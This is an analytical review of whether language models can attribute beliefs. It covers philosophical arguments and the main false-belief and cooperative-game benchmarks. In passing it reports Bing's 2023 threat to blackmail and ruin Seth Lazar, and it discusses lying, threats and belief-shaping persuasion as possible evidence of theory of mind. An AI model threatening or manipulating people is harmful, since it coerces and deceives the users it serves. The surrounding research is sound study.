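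The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Prayer might have caused the rain. More plausibly, long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. The records fit both explanations, but only under the first would rain become more likely if someone intervened and prayed for no particular reason. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is the chance of rain when people are seen to pray, and P(rain | do(prayer)) is the chance of rain if someone makes the prayer happen. P(rain | prayer) can be high even when P(rain | do(prayer)) is no higher than the usual chance of rain.

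This is hard to dispute for bare records. The second premise is more doubtful, because the text that language models learn from also includes explanations of why prayer and rain go together, and many reports of people who changed something and saw what happened. Tiehen cites a 2023 *Amstat News* interview with Pearl for the view that the limit applies to language models. In the same interview, Pearl says that one can learn a lot of causal information from books, though he adds that humans are different because they are born with a causal template. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* takes this as a change of view and argues that a powerful enough learner could pick up causality from descriptions of what agents did and what followed.

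Some experimental evidence supports this. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a system trained only by observation can learn strategies for finding out what causes what, and use them once it can act. Explanations in the training data help. The experiments used simplified environments, and according to the paper, systems that also learn by acting should do better. Developers now often train agents by letting them act and scoring the results, so a model in an agent may not be "standard" in Tiehen's sense. Wu and Yu go further in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, arguing that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, although they still see value in his causal models. Tiehen acknowledges that the point is controversial and mostly asks what would follow if Pearl were right.

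Premise 4 excludes the view that people understand each other by simulation. Tiehen sets this view aside and invites those who hold it to treat his argument as conditional. He supports premise 5 with a toy theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard the words "pain" and "anxiety" could learn them from this theory as names for whatever fills the two gaps between damage and nail-biting, but only if they already understood "causes".

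If the argument is sound, language models' success on false-belief tasks still needs an explanation. Tiehen proposes that they learn how mental *terms* are related, rather than how mental *states* are. A child has to infer Joanna's pain, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", so a model only has to learn which words tend to occur together. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish similarly between causal and associative theory of mind, and based on a persuasion game, they credit OpenAI's o3 model only with the associative kind.

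This explanation works best for stories that mention mental states. Marta's account of the budget mentions none. It says that Deniz saved a file and went home, and that someone moved the file. To predict where he will look, the model has to get from these events to his action, but the text never mentions the belief that connects them. The model may still make the prediction by association alone, but it has to do so without the word "belief" to help it.

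Tiehen also argues that a system with a theory of mind should use it all the time, by pleading, bargaining, lying or making threats to get what it wants. Regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would therefore count against his view, and would impress him much more than any score on a false-belief task. He was unimpressed by the cases he knew of. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing to follow this up.

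Such behaviour would be good evidence of a theory of mind, but its absence is weak evidence against one, because honest people have a theory of mind too and developers train assistants not to manipulate their users. The prediction also assumes that the model has goals of its own, which Tiehen's argument otherwise leaves open. A system might understand how to deceive Deniz but have no reason to. A system can also influence minds without threats or lies. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that recent models can often plan actions that give others particular beliefs, and do so better when the beliefs are true.

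### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett would have started with the system's behaviour rather than looked for a causal theory inside it. In his example of a chess computer, it is far easier to predict the next move by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will do what makes sense than by studying its circuits or program. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if the method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

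Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this family of views interpretationism. An obvious worry is that it attributes beliefs too easily. One can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. The usual answer is that a system's behaviour has to be complex enough for beliefs and desires to be the best explanation, and a thermostat's behaviour has a much simpler one.

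The stance has two levels when applied to theory of mind. Marta's agent attributes a belief to Deniz if we can best predict the agent by supposing that it thinks Deniz believes something. Suppose Marta tells it that Deniz logged in on Friday night and saw the budget in Final. Anyone who credits the agent with a view of what Deniz thinks will expect it to drop the warning note. If such expectations hold across many situations, Dennett would see little point in asking whether the agent really has a theory of mind. Tiehen would reply that word associations might produce the same behaviour, with Block's machine as the extreme case.

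Dennett's position and that of Muchovej and colleagues are closer than they look. Muchovej and colleagues refer to a causal model, but they measured coherence, abstractness and consistency using only GPT-4o's outputs. A system whose predictions and explanations contradict each other is also hard to predict from Dennett's intentional stance.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist criterion into an experiment about models' own beliefs. They gave models 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including probability estimates, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some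 of the outputs and used it to predict the rest.

This worked well with the most capable models. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Less capable models did much worse, and their decisions tended to vary with the wording. Someone who maximises expected value would use the same threshold whether told to act when the probability is above one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at 2:1 odds, but these models often required more certainty before betting. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models believe anything. The test also covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

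### Whether attributing beliefs requires having them

Goldstein and Levinstein think a system has beliefs of its own only if it has internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such internal states. One of their examples is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program could identify whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model played just as well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

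They consider the second an open question. Coding agents make plans, carry them out and revise them when a test fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But small changes in a prompt can change what a model does, users set the agents' goals, and each session starts from nothing. Some of these doubts are weaker than others. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the best models have become fairly stable across wordings. An employee who takes on a task from a manager can still want to finish it. And an agent with an external store, like Marta's, can carry information from one session to the next, although what it stores may not be *beliefs*.

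If the sceptics are right that Marta's agent has no beliefs, could it still attribute one to Deniz? A system can have mental states without being able to attribute them, as a dog can want its dinner without any idea of what wanting is. Tiehen relies on this when he takes no stand on whether language models have intentions and denies only that they have intentions *about* mental states.

There are two reasons to think that a system needs beliefs of its own to attribute beliefs to others. First, attributing a belief to Deniz, in the ordinary sense, means believing something about him, which a system with no beliefs can't do. Second, if understanding others works by simulation, a system needs some decision-making of its own that it can run as if it were in the other person's position.

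In a thinner sense, though, it doesn't. The small program that Muchovej and colleagues used for comparison is a good example. It takes in Jason's beliefs, desires and costs and predicts what he will do. It is coherent, it gives matching answers in both worlds, and inverting it with Bayes' rule would give consistent inferences about his mind. Yet nobody would say it believes anything, and few would say it understands Jason.

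If so, the three features can't be sufficient for a theory of mind in any sense that would interest Marta. The program works only because a person has already turned the story into a list of beliefs, desires and costs. Her agent gets no such list, so it has to work out from an ordinary message that Deniz went home before the move, that this affects what he thinks, and that he won't learn about the move just because the folder is shared. It also has to do this in situations that nobody prepared for it. If an agent could do this reliably, she would have good reason to trust its next prediction about Deniz, whether or not it had beliefs of its own.

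## Story tests of belief attribution and what their controls rule out

Most tests of whether language models can attribute beliefs are short stories followed by a question. A correct answer can have several explanations, and testers change the story to try to rule out alternatives. Kosinski (2023) published an early and much-disputed set of 40 such tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

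One task is about a bag of popcorn whose label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes a sentence in which Sam phones a friend to say what her bag is full of. Half of the tasks follow this plot, which psychologists call unexpected contents, and the other half follow the story of Sally and her marble.

Each task has eight scenarios. In one, Sam has a false belief about what is in the bag. Three "true-belief controls" each change one detail to make her belief correct: she looks into the bag, the label is accurate, or a cousin she trusts tells her what the bag contains. The other four scenarios repeat these stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. For every scenario, the model completes one sentence about the real contents and one about Sam's belief. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all 16 completions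 were right.

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. Kosinski put GPT-4 level with six-year-old children, although studies of children usually score less strictly. Strict scoring also magnifies small differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, a model that got each of a task's 16 completions right 98% of the time would solve 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of the tasks, and one that got each right 90% of the time would solve only 19%. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a model that follows a wrong rule of the kind the controls are meant to catch will fail the same control repeatedly.

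### Memorised stories

Because published tests end up in training data, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write new scenarios in August 2021. The models' training data came from before September 2021. The tasks have since been online, so any newer model may have trained on them.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with people on several kinds of test. Both the people and the models scored at ceiling on published false-belief stories. GPT-4 may well have seen these stories, but Strachan and colleagues also wrote new ones with the same logic and different content. Scores on the new stories were nearly perfect too, which memorised wording can't explain.

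A memorised plot could still explain correct answers to the new stories. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, one referee complained that they all followed the same template as Sally's. The referee offered a story in which Beth moves Anna's concert tickets to another pocket of Anna's purse only after Anna has returned. GPT-4 still answered that Anna would check the old pocket. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was following the template, because the story doesn't say whether Anna was watching.

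### Cues in the wording

A model might also answer with whichever word appears more often, first, or last in the story. Kosinski's stories use "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, and the swapped versions detect a model that prefers one of the words. GPT-4 passed this check on the popcorn story. In 1,000 completions it always had Sam report chocolate, and after the swap it always had her report popcorn.

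In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) controlled for such cues more thoroughly. They used 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. Each story has 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions differ in whether the first character sees the move, which place the text mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence begins "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Because every passage names both places twice and the versions vary the order, a rule based on frequency or order alone would do no better than chance.

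The researchers ran the passages through 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They didn't read the models' answers but measured the probability of each possible next word:

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If a model gives "box", the original place, a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.3, the log odds of "box" over "basket" are log 2, or about 0.69. They should be positive when John missed the move and negative when he saw it.

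In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted reliably with what the character had seen, always in the right direction. Average accuracy across all 41 was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. The 613 people in the comparison, who each completed one passage, scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size. Seven larger models, tested separately, were all sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4%.

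Trott and colleagues also tested whether word statistics could account for people's answers. If people relied only on the regularities in text that a language model learns, then knowing whether John saw the move should not improve predictions of their answers beyond what the model's log odds for each passage already provide. It improved them by a wide margin for all 41 models. The best model's log odds still accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. So the statistics these models learned explain part of the effect of John's knowledge on people's answers, but not all of it.

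By contrast, word statistics could explain all of a smaller effect, in which both people and models were more likely to name the original place after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". The effect in people fell almost exactly in the middle of the range for the models. It may arise because we tend to say "he thinks" when we suspect that he is wrong.

The gap between 74.5% and 82.7% has more than one possible explanation. People may draw on something besides language, such as dealing with other people from infancy, or these 41 models may have learned less from their text than was there to learn. The sample left out the closed frontier models, partly because outsiders don't know how their developers trained them. Relying on "word statistics" need not be a shallow trick either, because a model could learn from text to keep track of who saw what.

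### Fixed templates

True-belief controls are meant to catch a model that applies the same rule to every story. In one of Kosinski's tasks, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The table shows where a model following each of several rules would say John will look for the cat.

| Rule | John is away | John watches the move | Mark phones to tell John | Mark puts the cat back in the basket |
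|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Basket | Box | Box | Basket |
| Where the cat is now | Box (wrong) | Box | Box | Basket |
| Where John put it | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Basket (wrong) | Basket |
| Wherever the cat isn't | Basket | Basket (wrong) | Basket (wrong) | Box (wrong) |
| Where John put it, unless he saw the move or heard about it | Basket | Box | Box | Basket |

The controls sharply lowered older models' scores. One version of GPT-3 solved 90% of Kosinski's original tasks, 60% after revisions to the stories, and 20% once it also had to pass the controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, so it can't have relied much on the crude rules in the middle of the table. The rule in the last row passes everything, but it is more sophisticated.

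Later models sometimes attributed false beliefs to characters whose beliefs were true. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints another team's scores on a reworded set of Sally stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would have missed its errors. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones.

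The same thing happened with the faux pas tests in Strachan and colleagues' study. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has put them up, and the question is whether Lisa knew they were new. The right answer in these stories is always no. Llama 2 did better than people, but it still said no when the researchers rewrote the stories to imply that the speaker did know. GPT-4 did worse than people, mostly because it answered that the story didn't give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not known, it got every story right. Without these follow-ups, the test would have wrongly ranked Llama 2 above GPT-4.

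A handful of controls can only catch the templates that a tester has thought of. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, therefore let a program look for the stories. Their program, ExploreToM, works as follows:

1. A language model suggests characters, rooms, objects and topics that fit together.
2. The program assembles plots from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple, salting it, or telling someone about it in private. Someone may watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone.
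3. After each action, ordinary code updates the state of the world and what each character knows about it. The code can then answer questions such as "Does Anne think that Charles knows the apple is salted?" without using a language model.
4. The program puts these questions to the model under test and continues with the plots that the model gets wrong most often.

The search uses A\*, a standard method that scores each unfinished plot as f = g + h and extends the plots with the lowest scores. Here g is the tested model's accuracy on the plot so far, and h is higher if the plot is unlikely to end up meeting the tester's requirements, such as a certain number of characters.

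The researchers ran the search with 18 sets of actions, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the resulting stories ranged from 9% to 77%. The lowest score came from stories in which people move objects between containers and between rooms. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so a score this low is possible only because the program had picked out stories on which GPT-4o failed. The score shows that the program could find many such stories, but GPT-4o might do better on stories written without trying to trick it. Some of the failures may not concern beliefs, because Sclar and colleagues found that models also struggled to keep track of where things were.

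Success on such stories would be more informative than failure. If a model kept answering correctly while the program searched for stories it would get wrong, it could not be relying on a memorised story or a simple template.

### Misunderstandings of the physical scene

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (February 2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the popcorn story, which GPT-3.5 had passed, so that Sam should no longer be fooled. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" as Sam's belief with a probability of 95% when the bag was clear plastic, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Ullman concluded that the model probably didn't have a theory of mind.

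Kosinski replied that a few failures are little evidence of how often a model fails, and that GPT-3.5 might simply not understand transparency. He compared this to children from poor families failing an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. Not understanding transparency could explain the failure with the clear bag, but not the failures on the other three changes, which don't involve transparency. The most natural explanation of all four failures is that GPT-3.5 relied on the label regardless of what else was in the story.

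Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) directly tested Kosinski's suggestion about the clear bag in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of, say, ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The researchers then spelled out the missing steps one at a time.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
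|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She instead visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She instead recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |

Explaining that people can see into the container made no difference. This goes against Keller and Eisenmann's explanation that the models make these errors because they have never seen a transparent bag. GPT-4 did better when the story stated that she recognised the contents. The last two rows suggest that the extra length and the mention of a mental state contributed to this improvement but don't account for most of it.

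The missing step, which Pi and colleagues describe as a common-sense inference, is also part of theory of mind, because it runs from what someone looks at to what she knows. Researchers have spent decades looking for this same link in chimpanzees. A model that needs to be told that the character recognised the ice cream has been given most of the answer. GPT-4's failure therefore looks like a gap in its understanding of other people as much as in its understanding of containers.

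Ullman had assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving altered versions of the Sally story to about 750 people, 50 per version. GPT-4 did badly, as Ullman would have expected, but people failed half of the alterations too. People did poorly when the character could learn the truth only after coming back into the room, according to the team's reply to the referees in Nature Human Behaviour's review file.

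Newer models still fail on some of the same kinds of story. Because Ullman's stories were by then public, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles for GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models no longer had much trouble with most of the altered stories. GPT-5, Claude and R1 got full marks on the see-through container with a wrong label, so they can evidently use the fact that people see through transparent things. But all four models did badly on Sally stories with transparent containers, where only GPT-5 earned even half marks. All four scored zero when the object lay *on* something rather than *in* it.

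In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. According to the answer key, Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view when Adu comes in. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the models would need to picture the room, but matching the story to a familiar template explains Claude's remark at least as well. The question is also a little unfair, because it can be read as asking where Adu, while still on the way home, expects the flower to be. People also seem to fail these alterations, so they are poor evidence that models lack something people have.

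### Scores in 2026

There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on ExploreToM or two other widely used tests, FANToM and Hi-ToM. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, with questions about who knows what. The questions in Hi-ToM are about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Marta thinks Deniz thinks.

The most recent scores come from *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which tested smaller and cheaper models on parts of nine benchmarks. One of these was *CogToM* (2026), a newer collection whose own paper had compared 22 models up to GPT-5.1. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FANToM, with and without help from a program. *OmniToM* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on false-belief stories.

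| Benchmark | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | Chung and colleagues |
| FANToM | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.8% | Chung and colleagues |
| FANToM | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unaided | 40.5% | Yi and colleagues |
| FANToM | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a program's record of events | 79.3% | Yi and colleagues |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.9% | Chung and colleagues |
| Hi-ToM | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.6% | Chung and colleagues |
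| CogToM | GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.5% | Chung and colleagues |
| OmniToM, false-belief stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3 | *OmniToM* |
| OmniToM, false-belief stories | GPT-5 | 88.9 | *OmniToM* |

These figures don't measure progress well. In the study by Chung and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 77.6% on FANToM, beating GPT-5.6 Luna, and it also narrowly beat Luna across all nine benchmarks. The models had to reply with only an option's label, which may not suit models that do better when they reason first. The two studies also used different parts of FANToM and scored them differently, so the 72.2% and the 40.5% aren't comparable.

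Larger models do better on questions about beliefs about beliefs. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Street and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level. In De Haan and colleagues' own test, which had up to five levels of nesting, Claude answered every question correctly and GPT-5 made one partial mistake. They also asked about plain facts in the same stories, which helps show whether a wrong answer comes from losing track of the plot.

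Yi and colleagues studied what makes the harder benchmarks hard. They had the model translate each story into a list of formal actions, used a program to compute the state of the world after each action, and gave the model the result. This nearly doubled Claude's score on FANToM and brought it close to the 87.5% that people reach. They conclude that such benchmarks mostly test parsing and state tracking, not reasoning about beliefs. But the "state" their program computes includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. In a case like Deniz's, that is most of what the model needs to work out what he believes, so the improvement doesn't show that reasoning about beliefs was never the difficulty.

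*CogRSI* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a different result. When the researchers told their systems who had perceived what, accuracy on FANToM's belief questions rose to about 91%. But their main system's share of fully correct question sets stayed at about 25%, because each set also includes questions about who knows the answer and who has access to the information. A system can evidently identify one person's belief and still be inconsistent about who knows what.

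The significance of a near-perfect score depends on how the testers chose the stories. GPT-5 scored near-perfectly on the curse-of-knowledge task in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, but that test used 54 versions of a single plot that varied the names, colours, objects and what the model was told. A near-perfect score on FANToM would cover more situations, although a model trained after its publication in 2023 may have seen the questions. A near-perfect score would be most informative on new ExploreToM stories that the program found by searching with that same model as its target. This would rule out memorised stories, cues in the wording and any template much simpler than keeping a record of who saw and heard what as explanations for the score.

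It would not show that the model understands beliefs in any richer sense, since the code that marks ExploreToM's questions gets all of them right by construction. It also would not show that the model's predictions and explanations are consistent with each other, and GPT-4o's were not in ContainerWorld. All of these tests ask the model directly about someone's belief. Marta asked her agent where Deniz would look, but she would have wanted the warning for him even if she hadn't thought to ask.

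## Tests that require acting on what others know

Suppose Marta asks her agent only to move the budget and doesn't mention Deniz. The agent may not warn him, even though it would have answered "Drafts" if she had asked where he would look. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Most tests measure only the first, on the assumption that anyone who can make a prediction will also use it. That assumption is usually safe with people, but Riemer and colleagues found that it fails for some language models.

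### Predicting a move and responding to it

The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who notices should choose paper and win nearly every round.

In these games, Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the share of the opponent's moves that the model predicts correctly. (Their general definition also covers predictions about beliefs, intentions and emotions.) They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much the model lost by not playing as well as it could have against this particular opponent:

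regret = (r₁\* − r₁) + (r₂\* − r₂) + … + (r_T\* − r_T)

Here r₁ is what the model earned in the first round, r₁\* is what the best possible player would have earned, and T is the number of rounds. The table gives the regret per round, which averages 1 point for a player choosing at random.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
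| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

A model can be good at predicting an opponent's moves or at playing against it without being good at both. Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves well but played hardly better than chance. The distilled DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, won almost every round but was poor at predicting its opponent's next move.

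The program in the last row achieves low regret by keeping a table of which moves have worked, and nobody would say that it understands its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept that such a program can qualify, because they define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves and don't require any model of another mind. An agent can therefore have functional theory of mind, as they define it, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Their literal measure has the same weakness here, since predicting that an opponent will play rock for the fiftieth time doesn't require any idea of what the opponent thinks.

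### Whether a failure to act is a failure to understand

Llama 2 may have failed because it lacked a theory of mind, or only because it was bad at deciding what to do. One way to find out is to give the model the prediction and see whether it still fails.

Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.238 a round, or 0.153 when the instructions also stressed maximising its reward. Both are worse than the regret of the simple program, which had no such help. When the researchers also removed the history of past rounds, leaving only the opponent's next move and the table of payoffs, regret rose to 1.275, worse than choosing at random. Since the model then had nothing left to work out about its opponent, its trouble must lie in using the payoffs, and Riemer and colleagues blame difficulty reasoning over long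 inputs. These results are therefore good evidence that the models couldn't act on a prediction, but almost no evidence about whether they could attribute beliefs.

An earlier experiment had a different result. In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) rewrote stories like Sally's so that the model had to choose an action. In one, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model must say who would benefit most from being told where the suit is. The correct answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows.

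GPT-4 answered 93% of the original belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50% of the time. Guessing would give 26%, and people reached about 90%. GPT-4's score improved greatly when the researchers added the sentence "Owen will look for the suit in the cupboard". It could state the relevant belief when asked, and could evidently choose correctly once given that belief, but it often failed to come up with the belief unprompted. The added sentence is a generous hint because it names Owen, the correct answer. A hint that named nobody, and said only that the information was about an item's location, also helped.

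This second kind of failure does bear on theory of mind. If a system represents Deniz's belief in one inner state, that state should affect everything the belief is relevant to, including whether the system warns him. A system that states the belief only when asked about it has a narrower ability. But a tester can draw this conclusion only after checking that the system acts well when told what Deniz believes.

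### Telling others what they need to know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into a harder test. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, where two or more agents have to move objects and open or close things. Each agent can enter only some rooms, can send only a few messages, and knows facts the others don't, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. To succeed, an agent has to work out who needs which fact and send it in time.

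Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with every private fact revealed to every agent and rejected it if the agents failed. Without this step, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even with full information. They then gave seven models two scores. The functional score counts completed tasks, and the literal score is based on questions asked at the end, such as what state one agent thinks the fridge is in.

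On the hard half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, while the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. This headline comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first result counts only tasks completed three times in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. Single attempts at the tasks succeeded about 5% of the time. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an agent's chance of completing a given task three times in a row would be about 1 in 8,000, so the zeros add little information beyond the 5% average.

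The gap also depends on which half of the tasks one looks at. The table gives the averages for four of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

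The two Gemini models completed the standard tasks more often than they correctly answered questions about beliefs. On the hard tasks, their completion rates fell sharply, but their answers about beliefs improved. The researchers had generated both sets largely from examples that models had failed to complete, and used a higher share of these for the hard set. Selecting for failed actions tends to produce a gap between how models act and how they answer, whatever they understand. Still, the models completed too few of the hard tasks to be reliable teammates.

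Juneja and colleagues attributed 37 of the 40 failures they read to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent sent the number of the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, the only agent that knew which table to use tried to message someone it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach. Such failures may come from not considering what others know, but an agent could also know that its partner lacks a fact and misjudge when to send it. The check with full information can't separate these explanations, because revealing every fact also removes the need to plan messages. A better check would keep the facts private and give each agent an accurate, continually updated list of who knows what.

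### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the planning from the task. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win if they choose the same word, and they can't communicate. So they need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to make it.

In one round, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows, which both players learn from the instructions.

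| What the players know | Best choice for both | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It is the only word that belongs to both professions |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not the reverse | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to choose the surgeon's |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It is the only word that doesn't depend on a profession |

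A model could get "stitches" just by looking for a word that goes with both professions, without taking into account what anyone knows. The second condition is more demanding, at least for the tailor, who has to ignore both "fabric" and the shared word "stitches". The surgeon can get it right by picking the most surgical word. In the third condition, both players have to set aside what they know about themselves. No single habit, such as always choosing the shared word, works in all three conditions.

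Each of the 14 models played ten such scenarios in each of the three conditions with each of three prompts, for 90 games per model and 1,260 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game in the first two conditions, whichever prompt it received. In the third, it had difficulty unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models chose the expected word in fewer than half of the games in the first condition and in roughly 20 to 30% in the second. In the third, they chose it in 10 to 30% of games with the helpful prompt and almost never without it. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word in 1 of 16 games, or about 6%.

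In the third condition, players usually failed by choosing the word for their own profession, as if the other player could see it. Rocca and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found many claims that the other player knew something that, according to the instructions, they didn't. In other cases, the reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the players still failed to match, so even this simple game also depends on whether models act on what they believe.

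Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is less impressive than it looks because it wrote the scenarios, so the "expected" words reflect its own associations, and it also judged the written reasoning. It was the only full-size frontier model in the study, and most of its rivals had only 1 billion to 31 billion parameters. Two of the ten scenarios are nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon. Each model played only with a copy of itself, which makes agreement easier. No people played, and they may well find the third condition hard too. One could argue for "stitches" there, because it has the most links to the other words.

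A tendency to treat private knowledge as shared also appears in a competitive game. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which Alice and Bob share four secret words in a fixed order, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice has to give hints that let Bob work out a three-digit code without revealing it to Eve. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Eve hears the hints but doesn't know the secret words, so she tries to guess the code using the hints and codes from earlier turns.

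The researchers asked models playing Alice to predict what Eve would guess. Every model they tested except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, but she did so about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and about a 4% chance of picking the right code out of 24. Reminding them that Eve did not know the secret words made no difference. This can't be a failure of planning alone, because the prediction itself is wrong. The models also kept giving hints that they predicted Eve would decode.

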